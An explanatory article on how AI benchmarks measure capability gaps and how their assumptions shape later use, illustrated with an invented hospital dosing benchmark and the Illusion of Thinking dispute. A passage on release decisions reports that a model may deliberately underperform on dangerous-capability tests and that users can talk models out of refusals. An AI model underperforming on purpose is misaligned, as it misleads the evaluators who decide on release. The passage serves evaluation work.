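# How research benchmarks expose gaps in AI capability, and how their stated assumptions affect later use

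## What benchmarks measure and how their results are used

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems under stated conditions. Benchmarking began with computer hardware, where buyers needed a common measure to choose between a growing number of machines. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the US defence research agency DARPA funded a shared evaluation of speech-to-text systems in the 1980s, which let researchers check their progress often when they had rarely been able to before. Today the developers of language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text) publish benchmark scores as evidence of what their products can do, and policymakers also use these scores.

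Nobody can test a system on every input it will receive, so a benchmark has to represent the rest. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes benchmarks as proxies for real-world performance and adds that people often treat them as evidence of something broader. Hardly anyone needed the particular categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, but high scores on it interested researchers because they suggested that a model could handle images in general.

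### From items to a score

In an invented example, researchers want to know how well language models calculate drug doses. They write 50 short problems, called items. Each item describes a patient and a prescription and asks for one dose in milligrams.

The researchers need a harness to test a model on the items. A harness is the software, instructions, tools and limits within which the model attempts them. Theirs allows one attempt per item and no calculator. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings that a description of a harness should include, among them the tools, the budget of text or queries, and how the evaluator accesses the model (directly or through a finished chat product). Changing any of these can change a score, which is why the definition of a benchmark includes the stated conditions.

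An item earns one point if the model's number matches the answer key exactly and zero otherwise. The model gets 36 items right, or 72%.

Whether 72% is a good score depends on what the researchers compare it with. They recruit 20 hospital pharmacists, who attempt the same items under the same instructions, also without calculators, and average 46 out of 50, or 92%. This average is a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same items. The description of the group matters as much as the number. The model's 72% might look superb against the sample that *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends, a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, accordingly asks developers to state how many people took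 part, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them. Many benchmarks have no human baseline. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found a comparison with one in 32.4% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed.

A capability gap is the reference performance minus the model's performance, under stated conditions. For example, if pharmacists working without calculators score 92% and a model scores 72%, the gap is 20 percentage points. The reference can also be the needs of a job. If a hospital requires at least 99%, the model's gap is 27 points and the pharmacists' gap is 7.

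### From a score difference to a claim about ability

The 20-point difference comes from 50 items, one harness and 20 people. Several assumptions must hold before it supports a claim about ability, such as "Language models are worse than pharmacists at working out doses."

The researchers might begin with the 14 items the model failed. On four of them it wrote "0.25 g" where the answer key had "250 mg". The dose was right, but the scoring rule gave it no credit. Counting those four as correct raises the model's score to 80% and shrinks the gap to 12 points. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation, not yet a diagnosis, because the cause may be ambiguous wording, a fault in the software that reads the answer, or an accident of that run. It describes a capability as a regular pattern across many similar items.

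One could argue that the four failures are real because the instructions called for milligrams and a nurse in a hurry needs milligrams. The disagreement is about the construct, the abstract quality the benchmark is meant to measure. The unit is irrelevant if the construct is arithmetic with doses, but it matters if the construct is writing a dose that staff can act on safely. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the construct and not something else. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, to illustrate the difference between construct, task, and metric. The construct (they prefer "phenomenon") is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A model could lose points on GSM8K by misreading a sentence rather than by reasoning badly.

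*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can yield the same score every time while leaving out part of the construct it is meant to measure. Researchers still often report benchmark results as if they were the same as general ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticises this practice, using mathematics as its example.

A model's accuracy on these 50 items is a different quantity from its accuracy on dosing problems in general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the two in *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its work on evaluation statistics. NIST defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance across the larger population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly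 in generalized accuracy.

Suppose a second model gets 41 of the invented benchmark's 50 items right, or 82%, against 36 for the first. The second model did better on these items. If they are a random draw from the wider population, the standard error of a score *s* on *n* items is roughly √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which gives 6.3 points for the first model and 5.4 for the second. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(6.3² + 5.4²), or about 8.4 points, and the usual 95% margin is about 16. The 10-point lead is well within that margin, so it doesn't establish that the second model is better on the wider population. Comparing the models item by item would probably narrow the margin, because both tend to fail the same hard problems. No formula helps if the draw was skewed, for example because all 50 problems came from a children's ward.

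The claim also has to hold when testers change the model's prompts, tools or computing power to get its best performance. This effort is called elicitation. With a calculator and a chance to check its work, the first model might get 44 right. The pharmacists would do better with calculators too, so the researchers would have to retest both. Real effects can be far larger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites testers who used tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques to raise performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. It also acknowledges that further improvement is always possible, so testers have no obvious point at which to stop.

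Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that, without an account of the elicitation, a claim about a model's capability is only a claim about a testing configuration. They audited papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" as a category. Among full-text articles on models that can reason at length before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether that feature was on. They did not rerun any of the experiments, so their figures don't show how many of the conclusions were wrong.

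Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. Contamination, the presence of benchmark items or answers in the training data, can make it look more able. If the dosing problems came from a textbook on the open web, the training data may have included the answers, and part of the model's 72% score may reflect memorization. Outsiders can rarely check this, because developers train on enormous collections of text whose overlap with a given benchmark is, as Nguyen notes, often unclear.

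A benchmark can also stop being informative without anything having gone wrong. Saturation occurs when the leading models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. If next year's five best models all get 49 or 50 doses right, the researchers can no longer use the benchmark to compare them, though they may have learned that the task is solved. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found saturation in nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied. They distinguish saturation from human-level performance, since models can overtake people and still differ measurably from one another. They also distinguish it from what they call stagnation, where the best models score close together but well below the maximum, as when five models all score around 72%.

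A measurement gap is an ability or behaviour that matters but that no existing test measures well. For example, every dosing item supplies the patient's weight, but on a real ward the weight is sometimes missing, and the safe response is to ask for it. If no benchmark covers that situation, there is no score from which to calculate a capability gap, and the absence of a bad result is no evidence that models behave well. Nguyen's example from current research is continual learning, the ability to keep adapting to new data over long periods without expensive retraining. AI systems are also poor at this, so a measurement gap and a capability gap can overlap. Nguyen suspects that the shortage of strong benchmarks is partly why AI systems have stayed poor at it.

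### Research, product choice and release

People use benchmark results mainly to learn something in research, compare products, and decide what may be released. In September 2024, Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 researchers, product staff and policy specialists in the United States about how they worked with scores. The group was small and mostly male, and practice has probably changed since. All the interviewees used benchmarks to compare models. In research, a better score was enough for a model to count as good, and one interviewee remarked that a paper that fails to beat the benchmark does not get published. Product and policy staff wanted to know whether a better model was good enough. Good scores seldom settled that question, and they mostly relied on other evidence, although a bad score could end a project.

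If the second of the two dosing models is the first after a new kind of training, a researcher will want to know whether the training helped. Both models answered the same items in the same harness, so the missing calculator held both back, and a flaw that affects both equally does not affect the comparison. If the result is a fluke, another group will fail to repeat it and some months will be lost, so the standard of evidence is fairly low. However, some flaws affect one model more than the other. The new training may have taught the model to write milligrams where it used to write grams, in which case four of its five extra points come from formatting.

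To choose between the two models, a hospital also needs to know that the ranking holds for its own patients and software, and that at least one of the models is good enough to use. One interviewee, who worked on medical benchmarks, had found that multiple-choice results did not carry over well to clinical settings. Exact-match scoring is also a problem for the hospital because it gives zero both to a dose that is off by a rounding error and to a tenfold overdose, a difference that a researcher counting correct answers can ignore. Better evidence would come from a trial on the hospital's own past prescriptions, with errors weighted by the harm they could do and pharmacists reading the output. The hospital does have some room for mistakes, since it can have a pharmacist check every dose and can change supplier.

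Release decisions add a further difficulty because the reassuring result may be a low score. A regulator asked to approve a dosing tool wants a high score and should worry about contamination, but a developer testing whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon hopes for a low score and should worry about weak elicitation. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for testing dangerous abilities. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design safer proxy tasks that resemble them, and try to get the model to perform these tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer holds it back or adds protections. If it fails, the developer concludes that it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to release.

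That last inference rests on two assumptions that are easy to leave unstated. The first is that a model must be able to do the proxy task in order to do the dangerous one. If there is another route to the harm, a model that fails the proxy may still be able to cause it. The second is that the evaluators got the model to perform close enough to its best.

In the research comparison on the 50 dosing problems, the lack of tools did little harm because it affected both models. If the questions were instead about handling dangerous pathogens, and a developer used the score to decide whether to release a model, there might be no second model to cancel out the effect. Testing without tools would lower the score and make the model look safer, while people who got hold of it could use any tools they liked. Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do. A model that has learned to decline hazardous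 questions scores zero on items it could have answered, but a user who talks it out of refusing gets the answers. Developers in the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that published *Frontier Capability Assessments*, therefore try to find out whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance. Some of them keep versions with fewer safety restrictions for testing.

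A developer may not need extensive evidence to release a new model if it consistently scores below one the developer has already judged safe enough. The Frontier Model Forum describes this kind of relative comparison as common practice. Even a large measurement error doesn't change the conclusion when a model is far below the level of concern. Near that level, however, a small rise in the score could correspond to a meaningful step towards the dangerous ability, and benchmarks become a poor guide to the size of that step.

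How much evidence is enough therefore depends on more than the quality of the test. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that assessors set the required evidence according to the claim, the severity and distribution of possible errors, whether those errors are reversible, and the feasible alternatives. By that standard, a claim that a model *lacks* a catastrophic ability is among the hardest for a benchmark to support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Barnett and Thiergart are somewhat more hopeful about testing for misuse by people, because evaluators can aim to match what a malicious user could achieve and can have better access to the model than that user. For harm that a model might cause on its own,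 evaluators have no such user to match and would have to get near the true limit of the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could currently justify believing that evaluators had done so.

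## Defining the capability and choosing the tasks

Designers determine much of what a benchmark score can mean before they test any model. They define the capability they want to measure, split it into parts, decide which situations count, sample tasks from them and choose an answer format. A review by Bean and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, shows how researchers usually make these decisions.

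The reviewers started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. A team of 29 experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Pairs of reviewers read 46 of the articles independently and agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so differences of a few percentage points in the results mean little. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

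### Defining the construct

Suppose the hospital wants to close the measurement gap in the invented dosing benchmark (the missing weights) and commissions a test of whether a model is "careful with prescriptions". To a nurse, that may mean getting the arithmetic right; to a pharmacist, querying an odd prescription; and to the hospital's lawyers, declining to answer whenever there is doubt.

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) summarise a framework by Wallach and colleagues that starts from this kind of disagreement. The loose set of meanings is called the background concept. Designers choose one meaning for a stated purpose and define it exactly, and this definition is called the systematised concept. They build the items and the scoring rule only after this step, so they can check both against the definition. Branford and Kraft use the example of mathematical ability, where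 a software engineer may want to know whether a model is accurate enough for an application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare its abilities with human thinking. One set of items is unlikely to serve both.

The hospital's designers define the capability as giving a dose when the request contains everything needed to work it out safely, and otherwise saying what is missing or contradictory and asking about it. They leave out arithmetic, which the older benchmark covers. The definition assumes that asking is the careful response (Assumption 1), so a model that replied "multiply 15 mg by her weight in kilograms" would fail, though some pharmacists might accept that answer.

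Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined what they measured. The article describes 47.8% of these definitions as contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. In its codebook, 225 are contested and 203 are widely agreed, which would make the contested ones a slight majority, so "about half" is the safest reading. Designers can still benchmark a capability whose definition is contested. There is no agreed definition of "harmlessness", for example, but designers can state the one they used and what it excludes. A definition of reasoning, for instance, can exclude repeating a memorised answer.

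This advice is older than the review. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) drew 46 criteria from the literature and interviews, and scored 24 benchmarks against them. The design criteria begin with defining the tested concept, explaining how it translates into the task, and involving experts in the field. Benchmarks received some credit for mentioning a criterion without meeting it, and a benchmark can meet the first two of these design criteria by clearly explaining a badly chosen concept and how the task tests it.

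### Parts and situations

Of the reviewed benchmarks, 61.2% treated the construct they measured as a composite of several parts. Measuring the parts separately makes a failure easier to interpret. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks that people find easy, began with widely shared social-media posts about elementary mistakes by language models. The researchers sorted the mistakes into five broad areas, such as visual perception and basic arithmetic, and assembled a pilot set of 500 prompts. Many prompts turned out to need several skills at once, so the researchers annotated and clustered them into 23 narrower abilities and wrote new items that each targeted one. Single-skill items are somewhat less realistic, because everyday requests mix skills, and a model might manage each skill alone but not the combination.

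The hospital's benchmark designers split carefulness into three parts: noticing that a fact is missing, noticing that two facts conflict, and going ahead when nothing is wrong. Without the third part, a model that answered every request with a question could get full marks. Assumption 2 is that these parts cover what the hospital means by "careful".

Next, designers decide which situations to test. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query that someone actually needs. Another 32.3% used partly real tasks, such as shopping requests from real people carried out on a mock website, and 36.9% used representative tasks, such as exam-style questions. Constructed tasks, such as questions about a fictional conversation, appeared in 40.7%, and some benchmarks used more than one kind. Designers have the least trouble showing that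 real tasks are relevant, but these tasks may contain private data and often have no single right answer. With constructed tasks, designers control what is missing and know the answer, but they have to argue that the result carries over to real situations.

The designers choose constructed requests modelled on real ones, each typed in English as a single message. Assumption 3 is that nurses will use the model this way, rather than in a conversation where they supply the missing weight two messages later. The designers ask pharmacists to go through the hospital's log of queried prescriptions to find out what goes wrong in practice, and this produces ten item types.

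| Item type | Correct response |
|---|---|
| 1. A child's weight is missing and the dose depends on it | Ask for the weight |
| 2. No kidney test result, for a drug that the kidneys clear | Ask for the result |
| 3. The allergy field is blank and the drug is a penicillin | Ask about allergies |
| 4. The drug comes in standard and slow-release forms and the request names neither | Ask which form |
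| 5. The time of the last dose is missing, for a drug with a minimum interval | Ask when the patient last had it |
| 6. A two-year-old's recorded weight is 70 kg | Query the weight |
| 7. Two notes from the same day give different weights | Ask which is right |
| 8. The total dose disagrees with the dose per kilogram on the same chart | Point out the conflict and ask |
| 9. The request is complete | Give the dose |
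| 10. The height is missing, but the dose depends only on weight | Give the dose |

Assumption 4 is that the log contains the problems that matter. It omits prescriptions that nobody queried, some of which may have done the most harm. Assumption 5 is that competent pharmacists agree on which facts each dose requires. The answer key depends on this agreement.

### Sampling the tasks

The ten types cover far more possible items than the benchmark can hold. The easiest way to choose is to take whatever already exists, which is known as convenience sampling. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it entirely and another 27.0% in part. They illustrate the danger with AIME, a school mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark built from them would not predict how a model performs on larger numbers.

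Designers can instead map the space and choose items from it deliberately, as 55.2% did at least in part, or use a fixed rule to select items from a larger pool, as 46.2% did. Only 17.1% drew any items at random. A score on a random sample estimates performance on the whole pool, but the sample contains few rare cases. Suppose that of every 1,000 dosing requests at the hospital, 800 are in order, 150 lack a needed fact and 50 contain a conflict. A random sample of 100 would include about five conflicts, too few to learn much from.

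Stratified sampling avoids this by fixing the number of items of each type. With 20 of each, the benchmark has 200 items, of which 100 lack a fact, 60 contain a conflict and 40 are in order. Suppose Model A handles 98% of the requests that are in order, 70% of those with a missing fact and 22% of those with a conflict. Its plain average over the 200 items is 61%. Weighted by how often each kind occurs on the wards, its score is

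0.80 × 98% + 0.15 × 70% + 0.05 × 22% = 90%.

Both figures are correct, but only the second estimates how often the model would respond properly at this hospital. That estimate depends on Assumption 6, that next year's requests will resemble last year's.

The mix of easy and hard items has a similar effect. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, place every item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and compare the benchmark's distribution of difficulty with the one its users care about. Let *W* be the average distance the items would have to move along the scale to match the desired distribution, and let *L* be the most that one model's lead over another can change per unit of difficulty. The lead on the benchmark differs from the lead under the desired distribution by at most *L* × *W*. If *W* is 0.1 and *L* is 0.5, the two leads differ by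 at most 5 points, so a model that leads by 6 points under the desired distribution also leads on the benchmark.

Sun and colleagues estimated difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks and found that 10 were at least 0.1 away from an even spread. Eight had no tasks across at least a tenth of the difficulty scale, so a model could improve within that range without its score changing. Sun and colleagues recommend the even spread only as a default for designers who don't know what mix to expect, and the hospital can improve on that default by using its log.

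Testing every variation would be too expensive. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues describe a trade-off between representativeness and cost, in which designers decide which kinds of generalisation to test and which to assume. They would focus on variations that people mostly handle well and models often do not, such as adding digits to a number or swapping an unimportant detail.

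### Choosing the answer format

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, and 40.0% of the reviewed benchmarks used them. However, they allow guessing and would undermine the hospital's test. If the options for item type 1 are three doses and "ask for the weight", the last option reveals that something may be missing, which the model was supposed to detect on its own.

Short answers with an exact-match rule remove the hint and most of the guessing. They suit questions with one right answer. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of difficult mathematical questions, requires answers such as a number or a polynomial and excludes proofs. Structured output, such as a form with fixed fields, is just as easy for software to read, but a model may reach the right answer and still fill in the form incorrectly. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting skill on its own, or allowing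 retries, to distinguish formatting errors from wrong answers.

The designers choose free-text replies because they are closest to what a nurse would see. A grader records whether each reply gives a dose, asks about the right fact, or does something else. Assumption 7 is that the grader can reliably distinguish a real question from a passing remark that weight matters.

### The eight recommendations

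Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations, and the first three concern the decisions described so far. They apply the recommendations to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and conclude that it is a generally valid measure of performance on such problems.

| Recommendation | What designers should do | How GSM8K fares |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State a precise definition, its scope and its parts | Clear definition, but no separate measure of reading and reasoning |
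| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for other skills and for the answer format | Arithmetic slips can affect the score |
| Construct a representative dataset | Sample across the task space, check item quality, include variations that trouble models | Varied and checked by people, but without reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Document the source, explain changes and compare results with the original | Not a problem, since the items are new |
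| Prepare for contamination | Test for it and hold some items back | No held-back items, and models do markedly worse on similar new questions |
| Use statistical methods | Justify the number of items and report uncertainty | Many items, several runs, standard deviations reported |
| Analyse the errors | Find out how models fail and whether the construct explains it | No analysis in the original, though later researchers supplied one |
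| Justify construct validity | Give reasons for each step from the concept to the claim | Explains how it differs from other problem sets, but says little about how word problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

In the review, 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid. The reviewers set a low bar, counting even articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Designers may skip items on the checklist, but Bean and colleagues ask them to explain each omission. Those explanations and the hospital's numbered assumptions fit naturally in a benchmark card, a structured record of what a benchmark measures, assumes and leaves out.

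### Keeping the items that models fail

Once the items and the answer key exist, designers can run current models on them and discard the items those models already get right. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) points out that an item every model always passes, or always fails, cannot show a change between models. When its researchers screened benchmarks on three models, between 7% and 27% of the sampled items in GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and IFEval had enough room for change.

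*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, is the best-known product of this method. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that several leading models would answer incorrectly. About 13,000 succeeded and went to human reviewers. At release, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, and the paper acknowledges that the low scores are partly by design.

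The hospital example shows how this affects a score. The designers take 1,000 requests at random from the log and run Model A on them. With the accuracies given above, A handles 900 properly and fails 100, which the designers keep. They then test Model B, from another company, and Model C, a later version of A.

| | All 1,000 requests | The 100 kept requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 0% |
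| Model B | 88% | 34% |
| Model C | 94% | 50% |

The selection has revealed a gap. Conflicting facts occur in 5% of the log but in 39 of the 100 kept requests, so the designers can see where A goes wrong. The improvement from A to C is 4 points on the full log but 50 points on the kept requests, which makes it easy to see.

However, C's 50% does not mean that it mishandles half of the hospital's requests. B's 34-point lead over A on the kept items also doesn't show that B is better, because the designers kept only items that A failed. Weighting can't correct this, because requests that A handled properly could not be included. If some of A's failures were one-off slips, it might get 12 of the 100 items right on a second run and appear to have improved without changing. *Humanity's Last Exam* similarly warns that small rises near zero are weak evidence of progress.

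The size of the distortion depends on how items are selected. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language datasets using 18 models in turn. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking changed with the choice of filtering model, and models built from the same base as the filter did especially badly. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) reports a smaller distortion. Its designers selected items with six models, tested a seventh, and repeated this for each model. Scores fell by 8–16%, but the ranking stayed the same, possibly because the designers used a panel rather than a single model and kept about 64% of their items.

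Filtering for failure also collects faulty items, because a model that correctly answers an item with a wrong answer key is marked wrong. Keeping the failures therefore adds Assumption 8, that the key is right wherever the model disagrees with it. If 10 of the hospital's 1,000 keys are wrong and A answers those 10 items correctly, all 10 end up among the 100 items kept, and the error rate rises from 1% to 10%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of the 99 physics questions it examined closely from *Humanity's Last Exam* had incorrect or unphysical reference answers. Phang and colleagues also found that their filter favoured examples on which human annotators disagreed.

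Benchmarks made of questions that AI models failed date quickly, because the questions were chosen using the models available at the time. By February 2026, Gemini 3 had reached 48.4% on *Humanity's Last Exam*, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. This is a large improvement on questions that defeated earlier models, but the score doesn't measure how well Gemini 3 would answer a typical academic question. It is an even weaker guide to office work, since mathematics makes up 41% of the exam (The Conversation, *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam*, 2026).

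Designers who want to find gaps and also describe the domain can keep two sets of tasks. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a set of 52 standard problems. Eleven of the 13 models solved at least 45 of them. The researchers kept that set unchanged for comparison and wrote 25 harder problems, on which scores ranged from 0 to 25. The harder set was still too small to rank the top seven models. The hospital could likewise report a random sample from the log alongside the 100 failures.

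### Benchmarks of general ability

The hospital's construct is narrow enough that its designers can list the situations it covers. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that such a list is impossible when a benchmark is meant to measure something as broad as "visual understanding" or "language understanding". Their title comes from a children's book about a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. They argue that any dataset is also finite and reflects the particular context it came from, and that enlarging it cannot make it cover everything.

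Raji and colleagues' two main cases are ImageNet and GLUE, a suite of English language tasks. ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that other researchers had built for another purpose, and range from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". About 45% of the images in one version came from the United States and about 1% from China. GLUE's creators informally asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and narrowed them down partly by licence, file format and how much room models had to improve. They didn't base the choice on a theory of what language understanding consists of, so a model that does well on all the tasks has shown only that it can do those tasks. Raji and colleagues also object to averaging across tasks, and quote the researcher Kiri Wagstaff's point that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms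 to eat.

They accept that such benchmarks are useful, writing that the deep-learning movement would not have been possible without ImageNet and that GLUE first showed how effective the language model BERT was. Defenders of broad suites rest their case on a more limited claim about the scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) accepts that an ImageNet score does not predict a model's error rate on other images, but argues that models' ranking largely carries over, which is enough for tracking engineering progress. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites a finding that ImageNet models kept nearly the same order on newly collected data, even though the benchmark had been reused for years.

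This reply answers the objection only where rankings carry over, and they carry over less well to images unlike ImageNet's. When pairs of models were compared on the nine scientific image tasks in *BioBench* (2025), the model with the higher ImageNet score did worse about 22% of the time, and about 30% of the time among the strongest models. A laboratory looking for promising training methods can tolerate that error rate because it will test the methods again. A biologist choosing one model to identify species would do better with the kind of benchmark that Raji and colleagues recommend, built for a concrete task in a known setting.

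## Showing that a low score is a real gap in ability

Suppose the hospital tests a new model on the 20 items in which two notes from the same day give different weights for a patient. Only 6 of the model's 20 responses include a question about which weight is right. The low score suggests a capability gap, but the designers need to rule out other explanations before they report it as one.

| Rival explanation | Check |
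|---|---|
| The item has no valid answer | Solve every item, or prove that a solution exists, before testing any model |
| The wording is unclear | Give the item to several people separately and compare their answers |
| The model ran out of room | Compare the length of a full answer with the output limit, and find where the first mistake occurs |
| The prompt was poor | Try other prompts on a separate set of items, then use the best one on the benchmark |
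| The model refused | Count the refusals and retest with fewer safeguards |
| The model lacked tools | Run the items with and without tools, and state which condition the claim covers |
| The human baseline was weak | Retest suitable people on the same items, with practice, enough time and a reason to try |
| The result was a fluke | Run each item several times |

Reading a sample of the failed replies is an easy first step. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an example of good practice in which testers try a subset of items and read the transcripts for spurious failures caused by the instructions, scoring or tools before they work on better prompts. In the pilot for *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, many apparent failures of perception came from underspecified questions. Its designers edited the wording until independent annotators agreed on what each question meant and what form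 the answer should take. Scoring errors can also produce apparent failures, as faulty tests did in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs.

Some of the checks can themselves produce misleading results. If the designers tried ten prompts on the 20 items and kept the best score, that score would partly reflect luck, which is why the table calls for separate items. Removing safeguards can also damage a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites an OpenAI model report in which the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests than the version without them, so testers who want to measure the upper end of a model's ability need to run both.

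### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Several of these explanations came up in a 2025 dispute about puzzles. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The researchers, who worked at Apple, worried that models had already seen the answers to standard mathematics benchmarks. They chose four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step, and wrote simulators that checked every move:

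- **Tower of Hanoi:** Move a stack of *n* disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.
- **Checker Jumping:** Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space. This takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
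- **Blocks World:** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, without tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) per attempt. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to about zero on large ones. Near the size where their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning, although they were well below their token limit. Putting the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

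Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted mostly by the model Claude Opus. In River Crossing, the researchers had marked models as failing on puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, but those puzzles have no solution.

Lawsen's other main objection was that the output limit was too low for a full answer with 15 disks. At about 10 tokens per move, that answer takes some 328,000 tokens, five times the limit. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the 15-disk solution, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials for firm statistics.

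By the same arithmetic, the token limit doesn't explain why accuracy collapsed at around eight disks. Eight disks take about 2,550 tokens, and even twelve take only about 41,000, which fits. An early draft of Lawsen's comment put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that models wrote out the whole move list again at every step. After readers pointed out that they don't, Lawsen argued instead that models choose to stop early, and cited an output in which a model wrote that it was cutting the list short to save space.

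In response, Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusion because models mostly failed River Crossing puzzles with three or more pairs, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. On Tower of Hanoi, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. A model that stopped to save space would leave a correct but unfinished list, so early wrong moves are evidence against Lawsen's revised explanation too.

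A collapse can also come from small slips that add up. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently, would solve the eight-disk puzzle 77% of the time, the ten-disk puzzle 36% and the twelve-disk puzzle 2%, even if the larger puzzles posed no new kind of difficulty. But a constant slip rate doesn't fit the Apple results well. A model that slipped once every 40 moves on average would solve the 31-move puzzle only 46% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Slips seem to become more frequent as the puzzle grows. Shojaee and colleagues also reran DeepSeek-R1 without the usual randomness in its choice of words, and it collapsed one disk earlier.

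*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) removed the two disputed features and tested another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, each request covered only a few moves and started from the position already reached, so every answer was short. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue struggled from four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without progress.

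The same model solved River Crossing puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when a solution existed, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the boat had four seats. With four seats, one pair can simply ferry each of the others across in turn, which takes 197 trips for 100 pairs. Puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat were much harder for the model, because few sequences of moves work.

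The impossible crossings and the largest towers therefore don't count as evidence of a gap in ability. The failure at around eight disks still does, because it appeared well inside the output limit and persisted when the model had to write only a few moves at a time. The remaining dispute is about what the test should measure. A correct program shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can carry the method out by hand, which a correct list of 255 moves does show. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools, comparing their test to a calculus exam in which the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. Someone who needs the puzzle solved, however, would let the model run the program.

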